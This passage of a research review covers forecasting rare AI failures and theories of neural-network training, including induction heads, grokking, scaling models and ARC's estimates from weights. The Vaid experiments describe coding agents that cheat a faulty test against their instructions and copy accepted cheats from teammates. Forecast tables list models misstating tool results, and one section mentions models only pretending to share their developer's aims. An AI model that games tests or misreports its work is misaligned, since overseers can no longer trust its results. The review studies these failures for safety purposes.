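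The forecast's main weakness is that it depends on ten scores. One unusual query can change the slope of the line, and failures rarer than any in the test may follow a different line. The probability of one exact answer also understates the danger, because a model can phrase the same information in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

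Better estimates for individual queries could improve the forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer to each query more efficiently, then applies extreme value theory to unseen queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes feeding its estimates into the method of Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. That could make testing more informative, though a predictable model isn't necessarily safe.

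### Working towards a rare failure in stages

Another approach estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues apply it to answers that run on for at least 20,000 tokens or repeat themselves almost endlessly (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026). They draw random points from a bell-shaped distribution and use a small language model's vocabulary to turn each point into a 40-token prompt. They run the prompts, keep the 10% with the most severe answers, and make small random changes to those to get new prompts whose answers are at least as severe. They repeat this until enough answers cross the threshold.

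For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. The cut-off rose to 1,719 in the second set and 8,118 in the third. In the fourth, about 33.5 per cent of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated chance of an answer that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which ordinary sampling would be expected to find only one such answer. On four easier cases where ordinary sampling was practical, the two methods' average estimates agreed within the margin of error.

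The result depends heavily on where the prompts come from. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by a factor of up to about 100. For one Nvidia model, the chance of an overlong answer was 55 per cent with one source of prompts and 0.9 per cent with another. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users will see the failure.

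### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to solve this problem with prompts from its own users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take random conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next response, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses with misbehaviour is the forecast of the rate after release. Because the conversations are real, they also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

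Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, though after its release. Some of the figures, per 100,000 responses, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
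| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting facts it had indicated were false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast, of a threefold increase, was almost exactly right, while the last was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

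For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 (54 per cent). With so few cases, these results are encouraging but not precise. Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, and a forecast can do well just by ranking them correctly.

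A harder test is whether the simulation does better than assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on the overall measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen beforehand. Its advantage was clearer for behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, where it did better on 8 of 11. The simulation is therefore most useful for spotting changes, which developers need to do before a release.

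Simulating conversations does little to reveal very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. ARC hopes that its estimates based on a model's weights will cover such cases.

### When use differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and OpenAI's simulation relies on next month's conversations resembling last month's. A failure rate is an average over kinds of query, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 coding jobs and once in a million ordinary chats. If coding jobs rise from 1 per cent of use to 20 per cent, the overall failure rate rises about 18-fold, even though the model hasn't changed.

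A developer can correct for this if it has measured each kind of query separately and can predict the new mix. Modest changes in the mix may not matter much. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But both sets were chats with OpenAI's models, and the data don't cover new uses that a more capable model makes possible.

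Attackers are harder to account for because they change their queries in response to what works. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. But someone who finds a query that defeats a model's safeguards can share it, and thousands of people may then send it. The extrapolation may correctly estimate how bad the worst of a million random queries will be but still badly underestimate the number of harmful answers, because the worst query now makes up more than one in a million of those sent.

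### Failures that spread between agents

Similar problems arise when models see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

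If each agent in a team of 16 had an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, we would expect about one cheat per team, and 31 per cent of teams would have none. But if the first cheats are accepted and 94 per cent of agents then follow, the average would rise to about ten cheats per team in the next round. Nearly every agent would cheat in most teams, and almost none would in the rest. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal the higher average or this split.

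Part of the difference came from the instructions. Agents in teams also read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, so even the rate for a single agent depends on small details of the setup. With the same instructions, adding one accepted cheat to the record agents saw still raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

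Catching the cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that works. The labels mattered a great deal, which supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the second is partly right too.

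Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Over the experiment, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

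These experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the exact rates are unlikely to apply to other work. To forecast failures in a group, a developer would need to measure how often an agent fails after seeing different numbers of failures by others, and how often agents will see each other's work once deployed. Vaid's results provide part of the first measurement for gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 44 per cent of the time with no accepted cheats in view, 96 per cent with one and 100 per cent with three.

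## How circuits learned inside a network produce jumps and smooth curves

The forecasts described so far come from measuring what models do. For a few abilities, mostly in small networks, researchers have also identified the parts of the network responsible and followed them as they formed during training. Their work helps explain how gradual change inside a network can produce a sudden gain in ability, and how many sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve.

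### Induction heads

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning. It also lets a model learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to its parameters. Part of this ability comes from a circuit that continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the text, and components called attention heads copy information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at that position and every earlier one. It copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query.

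Take the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", and suppose that each word is one token. The circuit works in three steps:

1. In one layer, a previous-token head copies each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query from the last word, "Mrs", and compares it with keys that reflect the preceding token at each position. The best match is the position of "Dursley".
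3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from there and raises its probability as the next token.

These steps work for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.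 Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss.

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the gain, because models might have learned at that point to combine the outputs of different layers, which would help with many things at once. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each key could mix information from its own position and the one before. This makes the previous-token head unnecessary, so a model with a single layer should be able to do induction. With the change, one-layer models gained in-context learning, which they otherwise lacked, and larger models gained it earlier than they did without the change. The team also removed attention heads one at a time from small trained models. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

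The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is weaker for large models, where it is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. Induction heads probably still contribute to in-context learning in these models.

Knowing the mechanism also helps to predict mistakes. As induction heads formed, models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An average loss would hide this error.

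The circuit may also explain why the jump is sudden. An induction head needs information from a previous-token head to find a useful match, so improving either head alone may help little. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar jump in a small classification task. The network at first picked at random between the two labels in its prompt, then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. Cutting the first layer's direct route to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the first-layer heads mattered mainly for what they passed to the second layer.

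In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. Doubling the length should therefore make the wait about four times as long. The result can't be used to predict when a jump will happen in a commercial model, but a mechanistic theory would need to make predictions of this kind.

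### Grokking and addition on a circle

Researchers have a more complete account of a network that adds numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round like hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17 (130 minus 113). The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right while doing badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement called grokking.

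By examining the finished network, the team worked out how it adds. It represents each number as a point on a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. The next layers combine the coordinates of a and b using

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a matching formula for the sine. Adding two numbers has become adding two angles, and a total above 113 just carries the point round the circle again. For each possible answer c, the network then computes

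cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

A single wave would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. For the sum 60 + 70, the wave with k = 14 gives the correct answer, 17, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998. The network therefore adds up five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the waves have equal weight, 17 scores a total of 5, while 25 scores only 1.4 because it scores low on some of the other waves.

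Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five waves from the output greatly increased the loss, but removing everything except the waves cut the loss by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas, each based on a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. A network that still works after such replacements is much better evidence for the account than a pattern in the weights, as was the case with the hand-set curve detector in InceptionV1.

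They then used the algorithm to define two progress measures, which track what is forming inside the network before its test accuracy changes. The restricted loss keeps only the five waves in the output, so it measures how well the new algorithm would do by itself. The excluded loss, which they calculated on the training pairs, removes those waves and measures how well the network could still do from memory.

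| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The wave algorithm develops over thousands of epochs in which the test results hardly move. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the remaining memorised answers act as noise that badly hampers the new algorithm. Test performance jumps when the network sheds them. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters, pushes the network to do this because the wave algorithm can solve the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, performance on seen and unseen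 pairs improved together.

### Whether progress measures predict the jump

Someone watching the restricted loss would have seen the jump coming, but Nanda and colleagues could calculate this loss only after studying the finished network, because it depends on which five frequencies the network ends up using. Other networks use different sets. They also say they can't predict when a jump will happen. A falling restricted loss shows that a circuit is forming, but nobody has a general rule for how far it must fall before test accuracy rises.

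Two of their other measures need less hindsight. The sum of the squared parameters can be computed without knowing the algorithm, and it fell smoothly before the jump. But many things could make it fall, and researchers can't tell from it which ability is coming. The team also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. This concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, when performance on unseen pairs was already improving.

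The progress measures therefore explain this jump, and at best could warn of later ones like it. A developer who has reverse-engineered one network could check for the same kind of circuit while training the next. But this would give no warning the first time an ability appeared, when a warning matters most. It would also fail if the next network learned the ability in a different way.

### Different circuits for the same sum

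Networks do sometimes learn modular addition differently. Researchers now call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the "clock". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. The best-known alternative is the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. Their midpoint is

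cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor points at half the combined angle, so the line from the centre through the midpoint identifies a + b. But the first factor depends on a − b, so when the two points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A clock network doesn't have this weakness, so two networks with the same test accuracy could differ in which sums they compute less reliably.

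The number of waves also varies. One-layer transformers used between three and eight frequencies, while simpler networks without attention used every available one, which would be 56 for 113 numbers. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the clock algorithm to other group operations, such as reshuffling a set of objects twice in a row. It proposed that networks represent each reshuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Addition on a circle is a special case, since multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that researchers had still failed to find a common mechanism across group tasks, or even across networks that do modular addition. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that the various addition circuits share.

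None of this shows that Nanda and colleagues misdescribed their own network, where the replacements worked. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found grokking and the clock's trigonometric formulas in an image generator that added numbers shown as pictures. But a correct explanation of one network may not hold for another, and this is likely to be a bigger problem for chatbots than for one-layer networks doing sums.

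### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

Induction heads are unusual because they help with so many tokens that the overall loss visibly changes when a network learns them. Olsson and colleagues point out that most abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would make no visible difference to the loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth scaling law for loss is made up of many jumps too small to see individually.

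They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a given skill or lacks it. In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount, d. Number the skills from the most to the least often needed, and suppose that the share of tokens needing the k-th is

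p_k = Z·k^−(a+1)

where a is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Networks learn the most useful skills first. After n skills, the remaining loss above the floor comes from all the skills they still lack:

d·(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ dZ ∫ k^−(a+1) dk, from n to infinity, = (dZ/a)·n^−a

So the loss follows a power law in the number of skills learned. If a = 1, the first skill affects 61 per cent of tokens, the tenth 0.6 per cent and the hundredth 0.006 per cent. Learning the hundredth skill sharply lowers the loss on the tokens it affects, but barely changes the average loss.

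Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law for size from this by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of parameters N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−a. For data, they assume that a network needs to see some minimum number of examples of each skill. With D examples, about D·p_k involve the k-th skill, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

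The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the exponent for parameters, and one determines the other. Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents come fairly close, since their 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data and they reported 0.28. Epoch AI's refit matches less well, because its 0.348 for parameters implies 0.26 for data and it found 0.366. The simplest version of the model probably gets something wrong about how language models learn from data.

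### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfied their assumptions. Each input was a string of 100 bits and a signal indicating one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4. As the researchers increased the size of the network or the amount of data, the network went from failing to succeeding on one subtask after another, while the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted. This shows that the mechanism can work, at least on data designed for it.

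They then examined Pythia, a family of language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The average loss of the six smallest fell as N^−0.083. The loss on some individual tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The quantization model can account for this if most tokens depend on several skills, though a process with no jumps would explain it more simply. The sudden drops may also be noise, because there was only one training run at each size, and Zhao and colleagues' 200 runs at each size show that a single run can be misleading.

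They tested this most directly by looking for the skills inside the smallest model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well and calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on each token. If two tokens depend on the same parameters, the model may be using the same skill for both. Grouping tokens this way produced many recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The exponent of 0.083 implies that group sizes should fall with a slope of −1.083 on logarithmic axes, and the measured slope was about −1.24.

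Michaud and colleagues consider this consistent, since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But with that much uncertainty, the test provides little evidence about whether the model is right, because it can't distinguish between exponents with very different consequences. A slope of −1.24 would mean an exponent of 0.24, and halving the loss above the floor would then take about 18 times as many skills. With an exponent of 0.083, it would take over 4,000 times as many.

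Later work has supported parts of the picture. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applied it to game-playing networks and found that the frequency of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago follows a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research that sorted a language model's training examples into groups and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss. It also cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. This conflicts with the assumption that frequency alone determines the order of learning, an assumption Michaud and colleagues had listed as a limitation.

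If the quantization model is right, developers could forecast sudden abilities by estimating how often each skill helps to predict the training text. A skill needed a tenth as often as another would take ten times as much data to appear. To forecast a dangerous ability, developers would need to know which skills it depends on and how common each one is. The clustering method is far too rough for that, and Michaud and colleagues call it neither very principled nor scalable.

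### Rival explanations of scaling laws

Some rival models also divide what a network learns into separate skills, but change how it learns them. In the quantization model, a network learns all its missing skills at once, and rare ones take longer. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which each skill starts to develop only after the previous one is in place. The loss should then fall with the same exponent in training steps as in parameters, which the paper finds closer to published results. The paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling, and for some distributions of skills the model gives an exponent of zero, which is clearly wrong.

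*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) explains smooth improvement without sudden learning, using superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A network of width m has m activations at each position and can represent a feature as a direction in the space of these activations. Only m directions can be at right angles to each other, so additional features must overlap with others and interfere with them. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so the part of the loss that comes from interference should also fall as 1/m.

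In openly available language models, the researchers measured an exponent for width of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. If developers increase depth in proportion to width m, the number of parameters N grows roughly as m³, so 1/m corresponds to N^−0.33, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes another part of the loss to depth, arguing that a transformer's layers mainly reduce error by averaging. But a matching exponent is not enough to identify a mechanism, as noted in the 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A better test would be to change the model's width or how often features occur, and see whether the change in interference predicts the change in loss.

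The most impressive prediction of an exponent comes from the statistics of language. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. From these two measurements they calculate how fast loss should fall with more data, without fitting any constant to trained models. The result closely matched GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on the TinyStories and WikiText datasets. Both datasets are small by current standards, and the theory covers only cases where data is the limiting factor. Even so, predicting an exponent this way is a much harder test of a theory than explaining one already measured.

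These explanations could each be right about a different part of the loss. For safety, they differ mainly in what they imply about abilities. The quantization model and the Domino model imply that the smooth loss curve hides jumps in ability, while the superposition account and Cagnetta and colleagues' theory allow for such jumps but don't require them.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want such explanations to form part of learning mechanics, their proposed theory of training. They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible:

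- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network whose layers only multiply and add, for example, learns the strongest pattern in its data first and then weaker ones in turn, so jumps can occur even in very simple systems.
- Networks become easier to analyse as their width approaches infinity. Depending on how the output is scaled, a very wide network either fits its data while its weights barely move or develops new internal features. Experiments with just 200 neurons show the same contrast.
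- Some overall measurements follow simple laws. Near a minimum with curvature s, a training step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs, so the steps overshoot by more and more if s is above 2/η. When researchers train networks on all the data at once, the curvature usually rises to about 2/η and stays there.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some training settings. One result is a rule for scaling a network so that the best step size for a small model also works for a much wider one.
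- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point, although how similar two networks look inside depends on how one compares them.

The rule for step sizes already saves developers from tuning their largest models directly. But none of the five shows that a theory could predict a particular ability. They mostly concern averages over a whole network or dataset. Simon and colleagues say that a theory of this kind would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

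Proponents of learning mechanics see it as the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability as the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as the psychology. Reverse-engineering the addition network belongs to the biology. Learning mechanics would explain why training produces circuits like the ones found there. Interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain, and induction heads and the waves in addition networks have already inspired mathematical work.

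Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to help regulators describe the technology, but otherwise to benefit safety mainly indirectly, through interpretability research. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, that a circuit occupies a limited set of components, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. This would help someone searching a model for a dangerous mechanism, because a search based on a false assumption could miss the mechanism.

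Simon and colleagues also respond to critics who say that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that today's networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but argue that theories of small pieces are already useful. Some critics say that researchers need a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think the field needs both.

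The objection that AI will understand itself before people do is harder to dismiss. One reply is that human experts will probably remain involved in any breakthrough. Another is that people will need a theory they can follow unless they trust AI systems to police themselves. The second reply holds even if the first proves wrong, and METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic makes the first less certain than when it was written.

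### Singular learning theory

A second research programme, singular learning theory, is trying to connect training to internal structure. AI safety researchers adapted it to neural networks from the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Like *You Are What You Eat*, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) traces a model's behaviour to its internal structure, and that structure to its training data. Test scores can't distinguish two models that behave identically in training but differently in use. One of them might, for example, only be pretending to share its developer's aims. Researchers therefore look for properties of the parameters that distinguish such models.

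Neural networks with billions of parameters generalise far better than classical statistics suggests. Under the classical view, a model with more parameters will do worse on new data unless the amount of training data grows too. Singular learning theory explains the discrepancy by arguing that the parameter count overstates a network's complexity, because many parameters can change together, in some combinations, without changing the network's output.

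The theory measures complexity by the learning coefficient, λ. Around a minimum of the loss, the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value form a region, and its volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If there is only one parameter, x, and the loss is x², the region's width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A lower λ means that more settings do almost equally well, so the parameters can be set less precisely.

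The theory then compares solutions by their free energy. With n training examples, the free energy of a solution is approximately

F = nL + λ·ln n

where L is its loss per example. An idealised learner that weighs every possible parameter setting by how well it explains the data will favour the solution with the lowest F. Suppose that a simple solution has λ = 10, and a complex one has λ = 50 but a loss lower by 0.01. The simple solution wins as long as 0.01n is less than 40·ln n, which is up to about 43,000 examples. Beyond that, the learner switches to the complex one. The free energy of each solution changes smoothly, but the preferred solution changes suddenly.

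This loosely resembles grokking, in that one solution replaces another. In this calculation the switch comes from adding data, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network switched after thousands of passes over the same data. Their network also moved to the solution with smaller weights, while the idealised learner moves to a more complex one.

So far, the theory's clearest success is its account of why large networks generalise. Its prediction of sudden switches is exact only for the idealised learner, whereas developers train real networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible settings. Hoogland says researchers therefore have to check in each case whether the predictions hold for real networks. The long-term hope is to choose training data that reliably produces the internal structure a developer wants, as materials scientists design substances with particular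 properties. For that, researchers would need to know which structures lead to which behaviour. The learning coefficient can't show this because it measures only how complex a solution is.

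## Estimating failure rates from the weights instead of from samples

Explanations of circuits rarely give a developer a number to act on. ARC is trying to provide one by calculating a network's failure rate from its weights. Testing also estimates this rate, so researchers can compare the two methods by the error in their estimates for a given amount of compute.

### Deduction in place of induction

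Suppose a second network reads each of a model's answers and outputs 1 if the answer is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average output over some range of inputs is then the model's failure rate. Testers who estimate this average by sampling rely on induction, since they run some inputs and assume that the rest are similar. To estimate it mechanistically, researchers deduce it from the structure of the two networks.

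The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a detector that outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one answer in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The failure rate is therefore 10^−18, and estimating it directly would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the rate of each condition separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples. This works only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

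ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If the inputs are 20 bits long, there are about a million of them, and a mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100 in a million, or 0.0001. That is far too low if the network always outputs 1. ARC argues that there would then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimate should change only once someone supplies it.

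An estimate can use the weights without being mechanistic. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes work by Unterthiner and colleagues, who predicted the accuracy of trained networks from simple statistics of each layer's weights, without running the networks on any data. Such a predictor is trained on a large collection of other networks, so its estimates are still inductive and could be wrong for a network unlike those in the collection.

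### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same compute. This assumes the method also receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure, and the explanation can be at most about as long as the list of the network's parameters.

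The precise condition concerns squared error. Let M(c, x) be the network's output, where c is one part of the input, called the context, and x is the rest. If G(c) is the mechanistic estimate for context c, and it uses about as much compute as N runs of the network, then it must satisfy

E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

where E is an average over random values and Var is the variance. The right-hand side is the error that sampling would have after N runs. The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply contain the answer, whereas a short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context.

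For a failure with a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the typical error from N samples is √(p/N). Estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 million runs. Matching sampling is much easier when p is below 1/N, because guessing zero then has a squared error of p², which is less than p/N. A method could therefore match sampling on the rarest failures without learning anything about them, although it couldn't guess zero for every network. ARC expects that a method good enough to match sampling on all networks would do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit, but the principle itself doesn't guarantee this.

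The argument for the principle is that large deviations have causes. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, and a rough argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the network use the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. An explanation that included this correlation could be used to correct the estimate without any runs. Another possible cause is that only the first ten bits matter, and the network happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation would then specify those ten bits, and the method would check all 1,024 cases. If there were only enough compute to check 512, the method would do only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC aims to match sampling in general, not to beat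 it.

### Explanations that people need not understand

Most interpretability researchers look for partial accounts of a network that people can follow. ARC expects large networks to be too complex for people to understand fully, so it doesn't require explanations to be understandable. An explanation could be a formal object as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce accurate estimates. But people couldn't check such an explanation by reading it, so they would have to judge the method by how accurate its estimates are on networks where they can measure the true answer.

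Someone also has to find the explanation. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using at most a fixed multiple of the training compute. If it used as much compute as training, the total compute would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Following the training may be necessary as well as convenient. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing the finished weights would not help, but a record of how their structure formed during training might.

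### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026 ARC published a set of test cases with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, described in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*. Several of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten parameters and takes a list of just two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to pick the smaller one. Both numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero. The network computes

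h = max(0, A·x₀)

k = max(0, B·h + A·x₁)

scores = C·k

where h and k are pairs of activations, A contains two weights, and B and C contain four each. The network picks the position with the higher score.

Rescaling the neurons turns A into (1, −1) without changing the output. With the right choice of B, the two numbers in k become max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). C can then subtract one from the other to give position 0 a score of x₁ − x₀ and position 1 a score of x₀ − x₁. A network with these weights never makes a mistake. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the 3.

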